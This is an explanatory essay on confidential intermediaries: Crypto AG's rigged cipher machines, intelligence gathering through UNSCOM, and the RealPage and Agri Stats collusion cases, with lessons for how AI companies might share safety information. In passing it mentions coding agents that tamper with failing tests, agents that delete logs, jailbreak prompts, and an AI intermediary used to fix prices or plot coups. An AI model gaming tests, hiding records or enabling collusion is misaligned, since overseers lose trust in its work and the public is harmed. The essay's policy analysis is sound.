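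In the mid-1960s, an NSA analyst realized that an electronic circuit could appear to produce endless random characters while repeating often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. Customers who ran the usual statistical tests would notice nothing. The NSA designed the internal workings of Crypto AG's first electronic machine, and the company then made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. The owners later required that rigged designs be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that the company be able to pass off any flaw a customer found as a programming or user error.

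According to the Crypto Museum, the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and estimated that the share would have been 29% or less without Crypto AG.

### Suspicions and the company's answers

By 1976, Italy and Egypt had discovered that Crypto AG's first electronic machine was weak. The company gave each customer its own improved version, which the NSA could still break with more computing power. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, worked out how to break its newest machines using only 100 characters of a message and their encrypted version. A few months later, the Argentine navy found the same weakness and accepted a fix that the NSA had designed.

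Argentina complained again after losing the Falklands War in 1982. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a respected mathematician whom the CIA and BND had recruited to make the weaknesses harder to detect. He blamed an old voice scrambler and said the main machine was unbreakable, and the Argentines kept buying. Each complaint ended with a repair or an expert's explanation, which probably reassured customers more than no reply would have.

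In 1977 Crypto AG fired Peter Frutiger, its head of research, after he had fixed Syria's machines without permission and the NSA could no longer read the country's messages. That year, he told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and weakened the machines it exported. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's committee on the intelligence services, the army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine to examine until 1982, when it got one that a neighboring country had bought. The office found that the circuit did not match the user documentation, but it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation.

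In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know that the company's machines were rigged. He came home nine months later, after the company paid $1 million that the BND had secretly provided. He then told the press of his suspicions. The Swiss police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any manipulation. The search for the owners ended at a Liechtenstein foundation with German money in it. By then, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service knew that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no evidence of this.

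The Baltimore Sun published further evidence in 1995, including minutes that listed an NSA cryptologist as attending a 1975 design meeting. Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed the allegations as "pure invention". At least six countries canceled or suspended contracts during these years, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The BND, alarmed by the publicity, sold its half of the company to the CIA for about $17 million.

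The CIA kept Crypto AG until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets. Andreas Linde, who bought the international business, told reporters that he had taken the allegations for rumors. He assumed that the governments using the machines had tested them thoroughly and would have stopped using them if anything was wrong. Some of those governments may also have trusted the machines because they assumed other customers had tested them.

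### What the Swiss inquiry added

The GPDel had access to Swiss intelligence files that the journalists had not seen, and it established that the Swiss service had known about the owners since the fall of 1993. The service had collected technical details so that it could break the weak machines itself, and later received those details with American consent. In the GPDel's view, this makes Switzerland partly responsible for what Crypto AG did. No defense minister learned of this before 2019. In 2017 the service's director refused to accept a written note on the subject.

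A government that could have exposed the takeover found it useful and kept it secret, even from its own police. A watchdog for an AI intermediary might be tempted to do the same if it could also benefit from the leak.

### Why UNSCOM needed the spies

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq hid much of what it had, and the inspectors had no satellites or codebreakers of their own, so they relied on governments for tips, experts and equipment. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Hans Blix, who later led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that inspections in a society as closed as Iraq's required information from defectors and intelligence agencies. Many inspectors also stayed on their governments' payrolls.

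UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the Iraqi units it believed were hiding weapons. TIME reports that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. In 1996 and 1997, couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). In 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and installed automated equipment.

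The units that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help both inspectors looking for a hidden file and a foreign government planning a coup or an airstrike. UNSCOM could not limit what the analysts did with the recordings.

### The reports of 1999

The story broke in January 1999, when confidants of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, told the Washington Post that he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, replied, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not." The Institute for Public Accuracy has collected both statements. US officials admitted receiving intelligence but called it a by-product of the inspectors' mission, and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

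In March, the Post reported a different operation. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 US technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. The technicians allegedly also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders (Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). UNSCOM reportedly neither knew about this nor benefited from it. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said that everything it did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been told (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

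The evidence for the scanners is stronger than the evidence for the hidden antennas. The US government confirmed that it had intercepted coded radio messages, while the account of the antennas relies on unnamed officials and documents that the Post did not identify. If both accounts are right, UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners but lost control over their use, whereas the antennas used UNSCOM's equipment contrary to its purpose without the leaders' knowledge.

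The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British airstrikes, but the reports made their return much less likely. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and now American officials had supported the accusation. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999. Rolf Ekéus, its first head, later called it arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament and blamed the British government for its dissolution (Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*).

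### How UNMOVIC changed the rules

The Iraq Inquiry lists several changes that a UN panel recommended. Inspectors should be international civil servants, and their relationship with intelligence agencies should be "one-way only", with agencies giving information but getting none back. Inspectors should confine their public comments to facts and leave the politics to the Security Council. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its staff directly (SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*).

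Independence could have left Blix's inspection agency with less expertise. The Washington Institute reported that some Security Council members pressed him to exclude experienced arms inspectors in order to placate Iraq, and that he resisted.

Inspections resumed in November 2002, and by early 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out about 300 at more than 230 sites. Blix reported that Iraq had given access to every site, promptly in all but one case (Iraq Inquiry). The inspectors still received intelligence, which in one case led them to hidden documents. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and neither did the American forces that invaded that March, so the stricter rules don't seem to have made the inspectors miss much.

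It is harder to judge whether the rules kept intelligence services from taking over the inspections. The inspectors were back in Iraq for less than four months, while the eavesdropping through UNSCOM went on for almost three years before the press exposed it. A one-way rule can't stop an inspector from secretly reporting home, or a government from bugging the inspectors.

### Who paid, who built and who could check

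| | Crypto AG | UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The customers, by buying the machines | Governments that lent staff and equipment |
| Who supplied the crucial part | The NSA and Germany's cipher service designed the weak algorithms | Israel supplied scanners, and US technicians installed the video link |
| Who could check | The company's engineers, and customers with skilled codebreakers | Anyone at UNSCOM able to take the equipment apart |
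| Time until public exposure | Almost 50 years from the purchase | About three years from the first interceptions |

In both cases, the intelligence services supplied the part that the other parties found hardest to make or understand. Technical tests raised suspicions about Crypto AG, but only leaked documents proved who controlled the company. Officials told the press about the takeover of UNSCOM.

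### Would modern safeguards have exposed them?

If Crypto AG's customers and UNSCOM had been able to use attestation, open code and redundant machines, these tools would not have helped ensure true inputs, the first of the five guarantees. But neither takeover depended on false inputs, since Crypto AG's customers typed in their own messages and UNSCOM's cameras filmed real sites.

Checking that the equipment worked correctly would not have revealed the spying either. A message encrypted on one rigged cipher machine decrypted perfectly on another, and two machines run side by side would have produced identical results because both had the same weakness. UNSCOM's video link also delivered genuine pictures while the antennas intercepted communications.

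Attestation would not have exposed Crypto AG's rigged machines, even though the secrets leaked during the process, where one would expect it to help. The weak algorithm was the agreed one, and a signed statement shows only that the agreed program ran, not that it was secure. Crypto AG would probably also have held the signing key. Attestation could have caught a machine that differed from its documentation, like the one the Swiss army examined. In Baghdad, it would have covered the software that sent the pictures but not the hidden antennas.

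Open code would have achieved more. Spörndli, who could study the design from inside the company, found a flaw, and soon after the NSA repaired it, his new colleague Mengia Caflisch broke the repaired version. If everyone had been able to read the designs, someone would probably have found the flaws sooner. According to the Crypto Museum, by the late 1980s the NSA was struggling to design weak algorithms that would survive academic scrutiny. But finding a flaw doesn't show who put it there, and Crypto AG's owners had planned to blame human error, so the weakness might have been public for decades without exposing the owners. Open code also wouldn't have revealed an antenna inside a box.

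Machines from different makers protect messages better than identical machines. A government could have encrypted each message twice, on machines from two makers with separate keys, so that an eavesdropper had to break both. This only works if the second maker is independent. Egypt eventually switched from Crypto AG to an Austrian company, Mils Electronic, which the BND also controlled at the time, though it is unclear whether the BND weakened its machines. The CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. For UNSCOM, a second video link would have added another place to hide an antenna. UNSCOM would have done better to let technicians from countries with opposing interests open the equipment before installation, much as both sides examine an information barrier.

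The problem with the scanners was output leakage. UNSCOM handed over complete recordings because it could not decode them, and checking UNSCOM's equipment would not have shown what the analysts did with them. A narrower output would have limited the damage without exposing anyone. Today, the governments could send their decoding software into an enclave, where a model would read the recordings and release only passages about hidden weapons.

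The three tools don't address capture itself, because they don't reveal who owns a supplier, pays its engineers or chooses its algorithm. The GPDel credits Switzerland's security to cryptologists who could test the machines and influence their design. But Switzerland was also among the countries that the owners allowed to buy secure machines, and its intelligence service had inside information about the weak ones, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, Swiss experts found and fixed weaknesses in several types of equipment, and another Swiss company had sold the government insecure devices.

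The committee concludes that a government should buy encryption only from suppliers that develop and build it at home, preferably under domestic ownership. Rivals who share one machine can't all follow that advice, because the machine would be domestic for at most one of them. They can follow the committee's other advice, which is to employ people who know how to break such a machine as well as check it.

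## Intermediaries accused of helping rivals collude: RealPage and Agri Stats

Unlike Crypto AG, which betrayed its customers, the American data companies RealPage and Agri Stats served theirs well, but the US government accused them of doing so at everyone else's expense. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and Agri Stats sells reports to meat processors. Both collected confidential data from competitors and gave back results derived from it, much as a confidential intermediary would. Renters and shoppers had no say in either arrangement, and the five guarantees described at the start would not have helped them, because those protect only the parties.

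### How RealPage used private leases

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how two of RealPage's programs, AIRM and YieldStar, worked:

1. RealPage collected data from the software that landlords use to run their buildings. The data included rental applications, new leases, renewal offers, tenants' replies and expected vacancies.
2. It trained models on many landlords' data. One predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others how likely a current tenant was to renew.
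3. For each building, the program combined these predictions with data from that building and its competitors, and recommended a rent.
4. The landlord accepted the recommendation or overrode it.

A landlord could benefit from rivals' leases without seeing them. Suppose two similar buildings on one street each have 100 tenants paying $2,000 a month. If one landlord raises the rent to $2,100, ten tenants move across the street, and the landlord's income falls from $200,000 to 90 × 2,100 = $189,000. If both raise it, only three tenants leave each building, and each landlord earns 97 × 2,100 = $203,700. Neither would want to raise the rent alone, but a program that both use could recommend $2,100 to both on the same day. Running the program in an enclave would keep the leases confidential but wouldn't protect tenants from the higher rent.

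The government alleged that competing landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to let the same software align their rents, a claim that did not depend on the software calculating joint income like this. Some features also favored increases. The software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation, and it would go above the ceiling but not below the floor. ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws* quotes a RealPage executive saying that "there is greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing.

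RealPage called the claims false and misleading. Its lawyer told ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation had prompted the first lawsuits, that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Fortune (2025) notes that landlords were free to ignore the recommendations.

### What happened to rents

Prosecutors cited a landlord who raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. One case is weak evidence of the software's general effect, especially since rents may have been rising anyway.

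The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim worked out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when, and matched this with rents and occupancy across many buildings. Managers who used the software raised rents more than others in good times and cut them more in bad times, which partly supports RealPage's defense. But a model in which users of the software acted together fitted the rents better than one in which each landlord looked after its own profit. They estimated the extra cost at about $25 per apartment per month. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month. Both figures depend on assumptions about how tenants respond to higher rents, so the evidence for some effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

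### The RealPage settlement

RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the owner's own private data and public information, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
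- The existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones trained on such data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- The software must be able to go as far below the floor as above the ceiling, and each landlord must set that limit itself.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the code.

A federal judge has since approved RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Greystar, a landlord that manages over 820,000 apartments, settled separately and also agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Courthouse News).

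Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the antitrust advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. His objection has some force, because the two landlords in the example advertise their rents, and a program they share could still move both to $2,100. The settlement restricts the secret data and some of the features that aligned rents, but many competitors may still take advice from the same software.

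### How Agri Stats ranked meat prices

Agri Stats gave its customers more detail. According to the complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the company copied data directly from processors' accounting systems, audited it and converted it to common categories. For each product, its weekly sales reports gave a processor its own average price for the previous week, the industry's average, the average of the top quarter, and its rank. In one report, a processor that sold about 19% of the country's marinated drumsticks in jumbo trays learned that its price was seventh out of eight. It could raise the price with little fear of losing customers, since most of its competitors already charged more.

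The reports hid which figures belonged to which company, but often not well enough. Some averages covered only two sellers. Suppose a processor charges $2.00 a pound and has 40% of the sales, and the report gives an average of $2.30. Its only competitor must charge

(2.30 − 0.4 × 2.00) / 0.6 = $2.50

The reports also helped processors predict supply. Breeder chicks begin laying eggs about six months after they arrive on a farm, so their number indicates how much chicken will reach the market later. In 2009, the head of Sanderson Farms told investors there was no sense in producing more because Agri Stats data showed "nobody's going to ramp up".

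Agri Stats solved two hard problems discussed in the earlier sections. Its audits kept processors from submitting false figures, and its "give-to-get" rule required anyone who wanted the reports to submit complete data, which prevented free riding. The government treated both as evidence against it. Members of a cartel are tempted to cheat on one another, and a trusted auditor makes cheating easier to detect. Agri Stats also refused to sell the reports to restaurants and grocery stores, which could have used them to bargain for lower prices.

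Processors participating in Agri Stats accounted for more than 90% of chicken and turkey sales and 80% of pork sales, according to *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Agri Stats' consultants also advised the processors, sometimes several competitors at once, and a pork executive summed up their advice as "Just raise your price."

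### Did the reports raise prices?

Marc Rysman, an economist hired by the government, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed to be low as to cut one that it showed to be high. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in 2019 because of private lawsuits. After accounting for other influences, Rysman found that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by over 20% after Agri Stats introduced a bacon report and fell by about 8.6% after it ended.

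This is better evidence than a single landlord's rent increases, because prices moved in the expected direction in three markets. But the lawsuits that stopped the pork and turkey reports may also have made processors more cautious about raising prices, regardless of the data they had. The bacon figures are useful because they cover both the start and the end of a report. No court has tested Rysman's analysis at trial.

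Agri Stats argued that there was no evidence of higher prices or lower output across whole markets. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), it compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking, which helps companies find inefficiencies. Its president told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company had been instrumental in making chicken production more efficient. That may be true of its data on feed and animal health, but it is hard to see how a ranking that puts the highest price first makes a processor more efficient.

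### Where the Agri Stats case stands

In February 2026, a judge refused to end the case before trial (Koenig (2026), in *Agri Stats To Face DOJ In May Info-Sharing Antitrust Trial*). The two sides settled on May 7. Agri Stats must stop its sales reports, stop ranking processors, and offer most of its remaining reports for sale to anyone in the United States. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reveal decisions about production. In reports covering at least half of a market, each average must combine data from at least three processors, with none contributing more than 70%. A monitor can serve for up to seven years. The American Economic Liberties Project condemned the government for dropping the case.

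Agri Stats has had to follow these terms since May 18, under an interim order that lasts until the court enters the final judgment or definitively rejects it. Private cases have continued. On November 24, a judge approved settlements of about $90 million between turkey buyers and several defendants, including Agri Stats, without finding that anyone had broken the law (PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026)). Other turkey buyers may take some claims against Tyson and another company to trial, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*.

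### When sharing information is illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn an agreement between competitors on prices without asking whether it did any harm, but if competitors only exchange information, courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

In the Agri Stats case, the government said an exchange of information is more dangerous when the information concerns prices, output or costs, when it is detailed and recent, when competitors trust it, and when customers can't get it. Such an exchange can weaken competition without any secret deal, because a company has less reason to cut its prices if it expects rivals to notice and match the cut at once. The government also said that sharing efficient methods can discourage innovation, since a company gains less from an invention that rivals can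 quickly copy. This concern would apply to AI companies that pool their training methods.

An intermediary can also be the center of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The intermediary, or hub, makes separate agreements with several competitors, the spokes. Usually a court must also find a rim, an understanding among the competitors themselves. In 2015, a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organized such a conspiracy among book publishers to raise the price of e-books. AI companies that jointly approve an intermediary's program would have a rim from the start, so the legal question would be what they had agreed to do with the program.

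Under government guidance written for healthcare but also followed by other industries, competitors could normally exchange data safely if a third party managed the exchange, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five contributors, none with more than 25% of the total. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew this safe harbor in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, but WilmerHale wrote in May that businesses were still waiting for them. The RealPage and Agri Stats settlements offer clues, but they bind only those companies.

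The old safe harbor would have worked poorly for AI safety anyway. Three companies could never satisfy it, because at least one would have to contribute a third or more of the data, which is above the limit. It also required shared data to be at least three months old, and a warning about an ongoing attack would be useless by then.

### What AI companies could share

For AI companies, the content of the information matters more than its age:

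| What the companies compare | Use for safety | Use for collusion |
|---|---|---|
| A type of failure, such as agents that tamper with tests | They can look for a common cause | Small, unless they agree to hide it from customers or reveal training methods |
| Dangerous capabilities | They can prepare safeguards | The leader learns how far behind its rivals are and can relax or charge more |
| Release dates | They can allow time for joint testing | They can hold back products together |
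| Prices | None | They can match one another |

The Agri Stats settlement makes a similar distinction. Agri Stats may continue to share some figures, such as death rates and medication use, only with contributors, because the government found no sign that these figures could harm competition. The death rates may cover only animals that are no longer in production. An AI intermediary could likewise report failures only in models that companies have already released. But the most useful warnings may come from unreleased models.

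Capabilities and release dates are harder to judge. If three companies agree to delay a dangerous model, they may be acting responsibly, but they are also restricting supply, as the chicken processors allegedly did. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A government order to delay the model would avoid the problem, because the companies would not be deciding among themselves.

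### The cybersecurity exemption and new proposals

Companies that share information about cyberattacks have clearer protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts them from antitrust law when they exchange signs of an attack or ways to defend against it. The exemption doesn't cover sharing prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. The law lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it.

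The Act would probably cover attempts to steal a model's weights, and perhaps techniques for getting past its safeguards. It would be much harder to apply to coding agents that rewrite failing tests, because no one is attacking the model. The antitrust waiver that two senators proposed in 2026 might come closer to covering such cases. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center to share information on AI security threats, but creating one would not exempt companies from antitrust law.

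OpenAI's policy chief may be right that the companies need no waiver to discuss failures, since courts would weigh the benefits. But the Justice Department said in announcing the Agri Stats settlement that it is "a significant red flag" when companies share with their closest competitors information they consider too sensitive for the wider market. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards fit that description, though there are good reasons not to publish them.

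The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2014, the department issued a favorable letter for TruSTAR, a platform for sharing data on cyberattacks. But a favorable letter would not stop customers from suing.

### A cartel inside an enclave

Narrow outputs are the most dependable protection for the parties' secrets, but they do little to protect outsiders. Three companies could ask an intermediary whether all of them would charge $30 a month if the others did. A "yes" is a single bit and reveals no one's costs, but it is enough for them to agree on the price. They could later monitor the cartel by asking whether any of them had cut its price.

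Collusion would be harder to prove if the intermediary erased its records. The government built much of its case against Agri Stats on emails and presentations in which processors explained how they used the reports. If AI agents negotiated inside an enclave that then deleted their conversation, investigators might find only that the rivals' prices had changed.

The researchers who proposed the AI auditor that reads all of a company's records acknowledge that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices, criminals organize and small groups plot coups. A coup plotter today risks approaching an officer who will report him. An AI intermediary could ask many officers in secret and reveal only whether enough would join.

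The researchers still favor building some versions, for two main reasons. Better coordination could prevent wars and help the rest of society organize against such groups. AI companies under competitive pressure may also need it to slow down when all of them would prefer to. They want projects to choose designs that favor defense over abuse, but say they are not yet confident which designs do.

The second reason is more convincing than the first. Three companies or a dozen generals can organize far more easily than millions of renters, so a tool available to everyone may still help small groups most. Agri Stats' customers already had the better information, and the company kept it from meat buyers.

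### A public rulebook and a regulator's audit

A public rulebook could list the questions an intermediary may answer and ban any about prices, release dates or customers. If the program ran in an enclave, a regulator could use attestation to check that only the approved version had run there, but someone would still have to police any other enclaves the companies used. Similarly, the settlements require Agri Stats to give 60 days' notice before introducing a new type of report and RealPage to let the government inspect its code.

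Publishing the questions would reveal a little. If a question about agents that delete logs suddenly appeared on the list, outsiders would guess that some company had seen this happen, and attackers might try to provoke it. The companies could show such questions to the regulator immediately and publish them a few months later.

Checking the published questions would not be enough, however, because companies could use harmless-looking ones as a code. In the earlier comparison of 50 failure types, three companies could privately agree that each would plant evidence of type 37 in its logs if it was willing to raise prices in January. Type 37 would then appear in the answer if at least two were willing.

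To catch this, the regulator would have to compare some of the submissions with the companies' original records, which would expose much more confidential information. Under the Agri Stats settlement, federal and state officials may receive whatever the monitor learns, and prosecutors may use it in court. AI companies that expected the same would be careful about what they submitted, just as pilots were wary of reporting to the FAA.

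A less intrusive arrangement would require each company to store its own logs for several years, and a court could order it to produce them if there were signs of collusion. The intermediary would erase its copies as planned and keep only the commitments and its answers. The commitments would show whether a company had altered its logs after submitting them. Rivals and the regulator would normally see nothing, but each company would be storing evidence that a court could later use against it, including evidence of failures it had reported in good faith.
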